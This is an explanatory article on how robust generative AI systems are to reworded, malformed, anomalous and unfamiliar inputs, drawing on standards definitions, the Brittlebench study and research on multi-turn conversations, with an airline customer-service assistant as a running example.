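# Robustness of generative AI to varied, anomalous and unexpected inputs

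## What does it mean for a generative system to be robust?

Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when its inputs or circumstances vary. Engineers have long demanded it of cars and aircraft. In artificial intelligence, the word usually comes up because machine-learning models often do very well under training conditions and then fail in use in ways nobody foresaw (Grote, Genin and Sullivan, *Reliability in Machine Learning*). *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, gives a medical example. A model graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists did. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor, even though the disease was the same.

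The retina model chose from a short list of grades, so a doctor's grade could settle whether it was right. A generative model has no such list and instead produces text, images or computer code piece by piece. A language model, for instance, calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, a sampling procedure picks one, and the cycle repeats until the text is complete. As Hornischer (2025) points out in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, the calculation is deterministic, and chance enters when the procedure picks a token. The same request can therefore yield different texts on different occasions, and many different texts can be correct, so "the same performance" cannot mean the same words.

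Hornischer avoids this problem by fixing a property of the output and asking how probable it is. Suppose the prompt asks for an interesting fact about Paris, and the property is that the reply mentions Paris. The model has this property robustly if, given that prompt, the probability that its reply mentions Paris exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. Using a single prompt captures only the effect of chance, but a tester can also vary the prompt and check the same property each time.

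An airline might, for example, use an agent as its customer-service assistant. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, in this case a booking database and a refund system. If a passenger asks to cancel a flight, many differently worded replies could be acceptable, provided that the assistant meets three conditions that a tester can check: it cancels the right booking, refunds the right amount and gives no false information about the fare.

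### Of what, to what, and within what tolerance

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines robustness as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The definition adapts an older ISO/IEC standard that had "any" in place of "a variety of". The change is sensible because no system performs well in all circumstances. Freiesleben and Grote cite the no-free-lunch theorems, mathematical results according to which some mix of inputs will always lower a model's performance. But the new wording doesn't specify which circumstances a robust system must handle.

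Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, take up this problem because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust without saying how robust or how to measure it. They begin with the intuition that a robust model is one where small changes in input cause small changes in output. They find that applying it requires deciding which output matters, which input changes count, how small those changes must be, and how stable the output must be. These decisions depend on what the system is for, so a system can be robust in one setting and fragile in another. Tamponi and colleagues group the decisions into robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*, and treat the acceptable loss as a threshold that depends on the context.

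The "of what" is some measure of performance, and the choice of measure matters. A filter that keeps harmful videos from children should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it also blocks some innocent films. A shoplifting detector may reasonably raise false alarms if it catches most thieves. If poor lighting made both systems more permissive, the video filter would fail at its main purpose, yet overall accuracy might barely change. For the airline, the choice might be between measuring the tone of a reply and the amount of the refund.

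Robustness claims can differ in what the system is robust to. Tamponi and colleagues compare two image classifiers for disease detection, both the same broad type of neural network. One team tested a kidney-cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack. Another trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams could report that they had assessed robustness, but neither result helps answer the other's question. A single score can also combine results for different kinds of change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, reports an average robustness of 70.1% on unseen tasks for one fine-tuned model. The model reached 96.3% when obstacles in the robot's path changed and 20.8% when the camera's calibration changed, so the average would badly mislead anyone planning to install it where cameras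 get knocked.

Freiesleben and Grote put all of this into one definition with four parts. There is a *target*, which should stay stable; a *modifier*, which varies; a *domain*, the range of variations that count; and a *tolerance*, the largest acceptable movement in the target. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if, for every setting m in the domain,

d(T, T when M is set to m) ≤ α,

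where d measures the distance between the two states of the target and α is the tolerance. For the airline, T might be the share of cancellation requests that the assistant handles correctly, M the phrasing of the request, the domain all typos, paraphrases and translations into the languages the airline serves, and α three percentage points. The tolerance should be tight where errors are costly. Freiesleben and Grote contrast a model that supports clinical decisions with one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

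Because the definition must hold "for every" setting, a single setting that moves the target too far is enough to break robustness, however rare that setting is. Estimates of uncertainty differ in that they weight each scenario by how likely it is.

Hornischer proves that the domain cannot, in general, be defined as all small changes. If a model's behaviour must survive every change below some fixed size, and chains of such changes link all possible inputs, then the model must do the same thing everywhere. Suppose an airline gives full refunds within 24 hours of booking. A request at 23 hours and 59 minutes hardly differs from one at 24 hours and 1 minute, yet the two should get different answers, and an assistant immune to all small differences would have to refund everyone or no one. Hornischer finds that letting the safe margin shrink near such boundaries makes the definition too weak,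 because typical neural-network classifiers would then count as robust however badly they were trained. Hornischer regards a probabilistic definition as more promising. In practice, for language, the size of a change matters less than whether it alters the right answer.

### Four kinds of change

The definition in *Trust in ICT 2017* (2017), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, is closer to the problems of daily operation. It says robustness covers errors during execution, erroneous input, anomalous or unexpected situations, and changes of context. For a generative system, it helps to separate four kinds of change.

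Rewording a request does not change the correct answer. When a tester deliberately introduces a typo or a paraphrase, the change is called a meaning-preserving perturbation. A perturbation is any specific change to an input or an environment made to check whether performance holds. An anomaly breaks an expected pattern, such as a malformed message or a record that contradicts itself. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was absent from the training data or very rare in it. The environment can also change while the request stays the same, as when a tool fails or a database adopts a new format.

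| Kind of change | A case for the airline's assistant | What a robust assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "cant make lisbon tmrw, pls scrap the booking" arrives in place of "Please cancel my flight to Lisbon tomorrow" | Cancels the same booking on the same terms |
| Anomaly | The booking shows a return flight that leaves two days before the outbound one | Notices the contradiction and checks before it changes anything |
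| New content | A passenger wants to bring a medical device with a type of battery that came on the market after the model's training | Finds the current rule, or passes the question to staff |
| Changed environment | The booking database switches from month-first to day-first dates, so that 04/05 now means 4 May | Reads the date correctly, or confirms it with the passenger |

Only with rewording does a robust system simply do what it did before. When the booking contradicts itself, carrying on as normal is the failure. A fair test has to give credit for a good question, and for abstention, which means declining to answer or handing the case to a person when an error is likely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology builds something like this into its account. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its framework for managing AI risk, robustness extends to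 uses that nobody initially anticipated, and in an unexpected setting the system should also keep potential harm to people to a minimum. (A later NIST (2025) pilot speaks of "contextual robustness", which brings in users' expectations.)

The four kinds are not equally easy to test. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on two sets of agent tasks, one of which simulates an airline's customer service. They gave the agents five paraphrases of each task, changed names and date formats in the tools, and deliberately caused errors such as tool timeouts (fault injection). All of these variations are easy to produce in quantity because the original task already supplies the correct outcome. For a question about an unfamiliar battery, somebody has to decide what a good response would be.

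The kinds also overlap. A passenger who uses a new slang word for cancelling is only rewording a familiar request, but the word is new content to a model whose training data didn't include it. Accuracy can also fall when every input is ordinary. After a storm, cancellations might rise from a twentieth of the assistant's requests to more than half, and if the assistant is weakest on cancellations, its overall accuracy will fall. The change in requests is a distribution shift, a difference between the mix of inputs that developers trained or tested a system on and the mix it receives in use.

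All of this is natural variation, which arises without anyone trying to mislead the system. An attacker, by contrast, constructs inputs to make an error as likely as possible, so good results on ordinary traffic give little assurance against attacks. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their measurements for agents, and ISO/IEC places resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts under security. Some behaviour falls between natural variation and attack. Freiesleben and Grote describe loan applicants who make small financial transactions purely to raise a credit score. Passengers who share a phrase that seems to produce refunds would be doing much the same, and they might not think of themselves as attackers.

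### Accuracy, consistency, reliability and resilience

Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true or accepted values, whereas robustness concerns how accuracy changes when something else changes. An assistant that handles only 20% of requests correctly in both calm and chaotic conditions is stable but inaccurate. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat good performance on familiar kinds of input as a precondition for discussing robustness usefully. They also distinguish robustness from generalisation, whereas NIST merges the two when it writes of "robustness or generalizability". Generalisation in the standard technical sense means doing well on unseen data drawn from the same source as the training data, so it does not cover performance when the source changes.

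Consistency means giving the same result when the same task runs again or comes in an equivalent form. Handling equivalent forms overlaps with robustness to rewording, but repeating a task tests something different, because the input is the same and only chance can change the result. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency across repeated runs by taking the share p of successful runs for each task, computing (2p − 1)² and averaging over tasks. Suppose two assistants are both 90% accurate on a hundred tasks. One always succeeds on the same ninety and always fails on the other ten, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds on nine runs out of ten at every task, so its consistency is (0.8)², or 0.64. The airline could send the ten tasks that the first assistant always fails to its staff and leave the rest to the assistant, but it couldn't predict which requests the second would get wrong.

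The word "reliability" adds to the confusion because sources define it differently. ISO/IEC's vocabulary defines a system's reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under *given* conditions, whereas robustness concerns conditions that vary. Rabanser and colleagues use reliability as a broader term with four dimensions: robustness, consistency, predictability and safety (by which they mean limits on the severity of failures). Neither usage is wrong, but "reliability" figures from different sources may measure very different things.

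Resilience, in the same vocabulary, is a system's ability to maintain its functions and structure through internal and external change, and to degrade gracefully when it must. Graceful degradation means losing performance gradually and safely. NIST stresses the return to normal function afterwards. If the booking database goes down for an hour, the assistant cannot maintain its performance on cancellations, so it is not strictly robust to that event. It could still be resilient if it tells passengers about the outage, stores their requests and processes them correctly once the database is back.

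### The retention ratio

A simple way to put a number on robustness is to divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones. Rabanser and colleagues do this for paraphrases, faults and altered environments alike, and cap the result at 1:

retention ratio = min(accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before it, 1).

If the airline's assistant handles 90% of requests correctly in their standard form and 81% after rewording, the ratio is 0.81 ÷ 0.90 = 0.90, which means the assistant keeps 90% of its original accuracy.

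The figure is useful for comparing systems of unequal ability, but it doesn't show the starting level, since a fall from 50% to 45% also gives 0.90. It makes the fall from 90% to 81% look mild, although failures have nearly doubled, from 10 in every hundred requests to 19. It also doesn't show which requests failed. Nine that used to succeed may now fail, or fifteen may now fail while six that used to fail now succeed. Passengers would care which ones failed, and whether the new failures were clumsy sentences or wrong refunds. The cap also hides any case where the change improved accuracy, which would suggest that the original wording was an unlucky one.

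Averaging can mislead the most. Suppose the 81% comes from paraphrasing each request in five styles, four of which leave accuracy at 90% while the fifth cuts it to 45%. The mean is 81% and the ratio is still 0.90. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the mean would pass, but the assistant is not robust by Freiesleben and Grote's definition, because one style of phrasing within the domain halves its accuracy.

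Small test sets make accuracy measurements noisy. Rabanser and colleagues use only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their benchmark because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, so a drop of nine percentage points is little more than two tasks. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* raises a more basic objection, that measuring robustness through task accuracy lacks a theoretical justification, and proposes a measure derived from a theory of model validation. Accuracy ratios are still easy to compute and explain, and they are much more informative when reported alongside the separate results.

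### What belongs to the organisation

Whether the airline copes with the unexpected depends on the people who build and run the assistant as well as on the system itself. Three terms from the study of responsible innovation apply to them. *Anticipation* is systematic work, before release, on what could happen and what could go wrong. *Reflexivity* is an organisation's examination of its own assumptions, commitments and limits of knowledge. *Responsiveness* is the capacity to change a system, or the course of its development, when new facts or concerns appear. ISO/IEC's vocabulary similarly defines resilience separately for systems and for governance, and the governance definition includes the ability to anticipate a disruptive event and adapt to it.

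Reflexivity differs from a model's *self-assessment*, which is its own estimate of whether its answer is right. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, then compared the ratings with the results to measure calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. In the battery example, an assistant that attaches 60% confidence to its answer is assessing itself, whereas reflexivity would be the airline's managers asking why their rules assumed that no new kind of battery would ever appear.

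## Does the answer change when only the wording changes?

Rewording is the easiest of the four kinds of change to test, but its effects are easy to underestimate. An airline employee who reads "cant make lisbon tmrw" hardly notices the missing letters, but a language model receives the message as numbers. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each token with a number. A common word such as "tomorrow" is usually one token, whereas "tmrw" may become two or three fragments that also occur in unrelated words. Spaces and line breaks also affect the tokens, so a change that a reader wouldn't see can alter the numbers the model receives.

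Training compensates for much of this because the training text contains many spelling mistakes. But some forms are far more common in that text than others, and models tend to do best with the common ones. The same applies to layout. A question can be multiple-choice, true-or-false or fill-in-the-blank, and *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites evidence that models are biased towards particular output formats.

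Rewording a prompt used to have very large effects on a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test of Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, in which the best prompt scored 45 percentage points higher than the worst, which scored only 9%. It was reasonable to hope that larger models with more training would no longer have this problem.

### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Meta, compared each model's accuracy on eight existing benchmarks before and after altering the questions in ways that don't change the correct answers. Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two require free answers, with models writing Python functions for HumanEval and solving arithmetic problems for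 GSM8K.

The alterations fall into four groups. Word-level changes add typos or stray spaces, merge or split words, or delete minor words such as "the" and "of". Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase to the question. Paraphrasing uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to change the vocabulary, change the syntax, or reword the question freely.

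Three experts and an AI judge then checked samples of the four word-level changes most likely to damage the meaning. The AI judge found five failures in 2,400 cases. But text that keeps its meaning can still be unlike what customers would send. The default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, so the typo results apply to very messy writing.

The team tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The table shows accuracy on the original questions, then the percentage points lost under the most damaging change in each group. All figures are averages over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, and the prompts included no worked examples.

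| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
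| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Word-level noise lowers every model's score by between 6 and 10 points, and larger models do only slightly better. The effect of padding varies much more between models. Adding ten quotation marks halves the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B (a retention ratio of 0.50) but barely affects GPT-5. Paraphrasing does little harm to any model except GPT-5. This is encouraging because paraphrases are the variation ordinary users produce most. However, Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrases may standardise the language and so make the questions easier, in which case human rewording would be a harder test.

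The team ran GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning, which probably explains why it started below Qwen 3 32B, and they treat its scores as a lower bound. They also ran each condition only once, so some of the differences are chance. The averages cover only six benchmarks, which makes them imprecise. The 95% interval for the word-level loss is 4 to 17 points for GPT-5 and 4 to 10 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the two overlap. The table is good evidence that commercial models from 2025 were still sensitive to surface form, but weak evidence that one of these two was more sensitive than the other.

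Changes in wording also affected how models ranked. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models on each benchmark, applied a single perturbation and ranked them again. The order changed in 63% of cases, but such a change can be small. If two neighbouring models swap places and the rest stay put, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings (1 when they are identical) is still 0.94. Extra spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, so they typically caused little more than one such swap. Line breaks and quotation marks changed the rankings much more, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.67. Scores from a single wording are therefore weak grounds for choosing between two models a point or two apart. *The Wording Effect* (2026) argues for reporting a range around each score.

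The worst results came from tasks with free-form answers. Word-level changes cut Qwen 3 32B's score on HumanEval from 37% to 1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48% to 2%. The models had copied the damage into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", so the programs wouldn't run. But HumanEval prompts are partly code, so a split word there is closer to a corrupted file than to a customer's typo. GSM8K prompts contain no code, and padding still cut Qwen 3 32B's score from 65% to 20%. Llama 3.3 70B lost less than 5 points from padding and gained 12 from augmentation.

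Accuracy fell steadily as the number of typos increased, and some pairs of perturbations cut Qwen 3 8B's performance on MMLU by about 45%. The size of the loss depended on which perturbation came first. Real messages often combine several such changes, so testing one at a time may understate the problem.

One explanation for these changes is contamination, meaning that a model may have memorised the test questions in their original wording during training. Contamination can't explain all of them, because rewording sometimes helps. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases in which a model failed the original question but answered a paraphrase correctly. Some results that look like memorisation may instead reflect sensitivity to wording.

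### How much of the error is due to wording

An average loss doesn't distinguish a model that finds certain questions hard from one that stumbles over certain phrasings. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the results. Let Y be 1 when an answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, and test every item in every wording. Then

Var(Y) = variance between items of their average success + average variance within an item across its wordings.

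The first term reflects stable difficulty, and the second reflects sensitivity to wording. *Brittleness* is the second term divided by the total.

Take two invented models, each facing four items in four wordings.

| Item | Model A, wordings 1 to 4 | Model B, wordings 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ |
| 4 | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ |

Both models are right 12 times out of 16, or 75%, so both have a total variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Model A's item averages are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so its results don't vary within any item. All of its variance lies between items, and its brittleness is 0. Model B averages 0.75 on every item, so all of its variance lies within items and its brittleness is 1. Someone who gets a wrong answer from Model B will get a right one by rephrasing the question, but rephrasing never helps with Model A.

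By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. It accounted for over half on MMLU and GPQA.

However, brittleness is a share of total variance, so a high score may not matter when that variance is small. Suppose a third model fails only one of the 16 cells. It is right 94% of the time, but its brittleness is 0.8, because 0.0469 of its total variance of 0.0586 lies within the one item that it sometimes fails. The score also depends on which perturbations the testers chose, since harsher ones would raise it. The team ran each condition once, so differences that would have appeared even with the same wording count as effects of wording. They therefore call the wording component an upper bound.

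### Does robustness come with mastery?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that once a model has mastered a task, robustness to rewording follows without special effort, so researchers could spend less time measuring it. They tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, from IMDB (judging whether film reviews are positive) to GPQA. They sampled 100 items from each dataset and ran each item in 24 configurations, combining two paraphrases of the instructions, two different numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions and two temperatures. (Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token.) An item counted as robust only if all 24 outputs agreed.

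Robustness rose almost linearly with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of its variance. On IMDB, where the models were right 95% to 97% of the time, they gave the same answer all 24 times on 81% to 94% of the reviews.

Some of this consistency follows from high accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right must nearly always give the same answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues account for this with a random baseline, which assumes that each configuration succeeds independently. If each had a 97% chance of success, all 24 would succeed with probability 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. At 80% accuracy, the probability is less than 1%. The models beat the baseline by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, so accuracy alone can't explain the result.

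But the baseline is easy to beat because it treats every item as equally hard, whereas most film reviews are plainly positive or negative and a few are ambiguous. A model that got the same 97 reviews right and the same three wrong in every configuration would score 100% for robustness. The gap above the baseline shows that errors cluster on the same items. That is useful to anyone who deploys the model, but it doesn't show that mastery *causes* robustness.

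The 92.4% figure has a similar weakness. It comes from 54 pairs of model and dataset, but most of the spread in accuracy is between the six datasets, which differ in more than difficulty. For example, the two easiest have only two possible answers, while MMLU-Pro has up to ten. Within a dataset, accuracy and robustness are less closely related. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were almost equally accurate on BoolQ, but the larger model was robust on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%. On MMLU, a 6-point gap in accuracy came with a 40-point gap in robustness.

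Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also draw on ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, but one of its results contradicts their argument. Llama 3.1 8B was the most stable model on FinQA, ToRR's set of financial questions, with a robustness score of 0.63 and an accuracy of 4%. ToRR measures how much a model's scores vary, and they vary very little when the model almost always fails.

The two papers disagree about what robustness is. Romanou and colleagues treat it as a separate dimension of model behaviour that average performance cannot reveal, while Ashury-Tahan and colleagues see it mainly as a by-product of competence at the task. They also disagree about whether the type of perturbation matters. In Brittlebench, quotation marks lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by 16 points and paraphrases lowered it by less than one. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found instead that configurations behaved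 like interchangeable noise, with none explaining more than about 0.5% of the variance in scores.

The results conflict partly because the studies measure different things. The 0.5% includes only changes that raise or lower the average. Every wording in Model B's grid averages 75%, so that method would attribute none of the variance to wording, although brittleness is 1. The tests also differ in severity. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used paraphrased instructions, tab characters and random strings, but no typos. They also compared outputs, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 24 times counts as robust, while Romanou and colleagues compared correctness.

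The theories would be expected to conflict on MMLU, since many models do well on it and yet wording is the main source of its variance. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that as models overcome the real difficulties, most of the variance that remains comes from wording, as with the invented model that fails one cell in 16. That is compatible with the mastery argument, because few errors remain. Saturation doesn't explain the GPQA results, since the open-weight models in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' experiment were right only 34% to 68% of the time. Guessing is a likelier explanation there, because a small difference in the prompt can easily change an answer that the model has little basis for choosing.

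The mastery argument holds up as a rule of thumb about tasks. *Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) supports it. The study reworded programming tasks for four older models and found them less robust on more complex tasks and more advanced topics. But the argument doesn't justify measuring less. Even on film reviews, the easiest task in the set, between 6% and 19% of items drew at least one dissenting answer. If an airline's assistant did only as well on refunds, many passengers' refunds would depend on how they asked.

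### One request spread over several messages

People often reveal what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much worse language models perform when they do. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page. The researchers cut 600 complete instructions into pieces called shards. One original instruction is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then explains in later messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt. A second model plays the user and reveals at most one shard per turn.

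The team tested 15 models on six tasks, including code, database queries and summaries, with ten runs per instruction. Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces over several turns, with an average relative loss of 39%. When a control condition put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, performance was 95% of the original. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the information over several turns, and only a little from rewording. Rewording mattered more for the smaller models, some of which kept only 86% to 92% of their original performance.

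The loss was mostly in reliability. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues defined a model's *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. A typical model could still do the task in a good run, but its best and worst runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart. The effect appeared in conversations with as few as two turns.

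For example, a model that tries to solve the snowball problem before it is told about the melting will answer three hours. The right answer is five, since Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour but loses 8. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose full solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier answers. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

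The loss is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, extended the test to systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Sharding lowered the average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 11.7%, from 43.6 to 38.5. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both conditions but lost 5.4 points. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points, although its results varied nearly twice as much from run to run.

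Rewording does much more damage in these systems because it changes what the search finds. With BM25, a classic word-matching method, putting the question in shard form within a single message lowered the score by 11.7 points. Three methods that first use a language model to pick out the names or keywords lost less than 3 points. But better search didn't close the gap. Even when the search had found every relevant passage for both versions of a conversation, the sharded one scored 11.6 points lower.

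A model's own earlier replies cause some of the harm, but usually only one or two of them matter. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed finished conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5, after replacing each earlier reply with "Acknowledged". The final score rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and neutralised one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one such edit improved the result, though most edits changed nothing. Some of these conversations would have improved on any second attempt, but in a control with Qwen3-14B, editing helped more than rerunning alone.

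Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute models' poorer performance in these conversations to the interaction between user and model rather than to a lack of ability. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) offers some support for this. When models had to gather the missing facts of arithmetic problems over several turns, GPT-5-mini was as accurate as when it could ask for everything at once, and Gemini 3 Flash was nearly so, while two Qwen models lost more accuracy as the number of missing facts grew. However, the tasks were simple and the users cooperative. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative performance drops of up to about 30% when users change their minds partway through, and some agents, including GPT-5.1, used all 100 of their allowed tool calls on software tasks.

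### Remedies

Some remedies change how people use the model rather than the model itself. The simplest is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, known as chain-of-thought prompting. Romanou and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.5 under three of the most damaging word-level changes. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6% with written reasoning and from 92.0% to 89.2% without it. (These figures exclude questions for which a script couldn't extract an answer, so they aren't comparable with the earlier table.) Reasoning therefore reduced the loss by 0.4 points, which is statistically detectable but of little practical use. An AI judge rated the written reasoning lower when the prompt was altered, which may be why it helped so little.

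Lowering the temperature makes answers to single messages more reliable, but it leaves longer conversations unreliable. Laban and colleagues found that setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 points to 2.8. In sharded conversations, where the instruction is split across several messages, about 30 points of unreliability remained even with both the model and the simulated user at zero. Tiny differences in an early reply lead to different later replies, so the conversations diverge.

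Repeating information helps more. In one version, a final message restates everything the user has said. This raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, recovering about half of the loss from the 93% it scored when given the full instruction at the start. A real system doesn't know which message will be the last, so restating everything at each turn is more realistic, but that raised the score only to 65%. Handa and Azad found that restating closed the gap completely for the search methods that pick out names and keywords first. Users can do something similar. According to The Decoder, the researchers advise asking for a summary of all the requests and starting a new conversation from it.

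Another instruction, tested in *Same Question, Different Answers*, is to write several paraphrases of a question before giving a single answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) changes the test instead of the prompt, scoring each answer option by its most probable paraphrase. This measures what a model knows more fairly, but it doesn't help a passenger whose phrasing the model handles badly.

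Changing the model itself means further training, and ordinary training to follow instructions isn't enough. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites evidence that models trained this way still do worse when valid instructions are phrased in unfamiliar ways. Newer methods aim directly at consistency. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness* trains on the same question in four formats, from multiple-choice to open-ended. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) generates paraphrases chosen to expose unstable factual answers, arguing that most existing paraphrases aim for variety and may miss the phrasings that cause this instability.

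The largest gains have come in conversations. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets the whole task in one message, the student gets it in pieces, and training moves the student's answers towards the teacher's. Models from four families reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. *MAIGO* (2026) uses a related method in which the reference conversation has a cleaned-up history. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to keep a short running summary and work from that. The training used only arithmetic problems split into pieces, but the model also improved on harder mathematics and questions about long documents.

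Chen and colleagues tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether the method works as well on the much larger models behind commercial assistants. An airline that rents such a model can't easily find out, because the method requires access to the weights.

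## What happens when an input is malformed, anomalous or new?

Users reword requests all the time, so developers see the effects in ordinary traffic. Malformed, contradictory and unfamiliar inputs are individually rare, and a system can do badly on them while its average score stays high. Its overall error rate is a weighted sum over the types of input it receives:

overall error = Σ (share of type i) × (error rate on type i).

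Suppose one type of request makes up 1 in 10,000 requests and the system fails on half of them. This weakness adds 0.005 percentage points (0.0001 × 0.5) to the error rate. If the type's share rises to 5%, the same weakness adds 2.5 points. For an airline assistant that handles 20,000 requests a day, these failures would rise from one a day to 500. A safety recall of a popular battery could cause this increase overnight, even if the model stayed the same.

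Training doesn't reliably remove such weaknesses, because it minimises average error across the training examples. Each example slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), so a type of input that makes up one ten-thousandth of the examples accounts for roughly one ten-thousandth of the adjustments. The model may still handle the rare type well, since much of what it learns from common cases carries over. But if it doesn't, the failure barely raises the average error.

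Random testing can also miss rare types of request. If a type makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no example of it, and the airline would need about 300,000 requests to collect 30 examples. But 1,000 such types would together make up a tenth of all traffic, and failing on half of them would lower the overall score by 5 percentage points. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would not noticeably improve that score.

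### Anomalies

A conventional booking program rejects 31 February because its date field accepts only real dates. A language model has no such check, and it will produce a fluent reply to almost any input unless its training or a separate program makes it ask for clarification instead.

When a message is empty, the model has only the developer's instructions to work from. In a customer-service exchange, the most likely continuation is often a helpful answer, so the model may respond to a request that nobody made. Garbled text is easier to handle than it looks, because the surrounding words usually show what a damaged word was. But they don't show which digit is missing from a flight number, and a model that repairs the sentence may fill in the digit just as readily.

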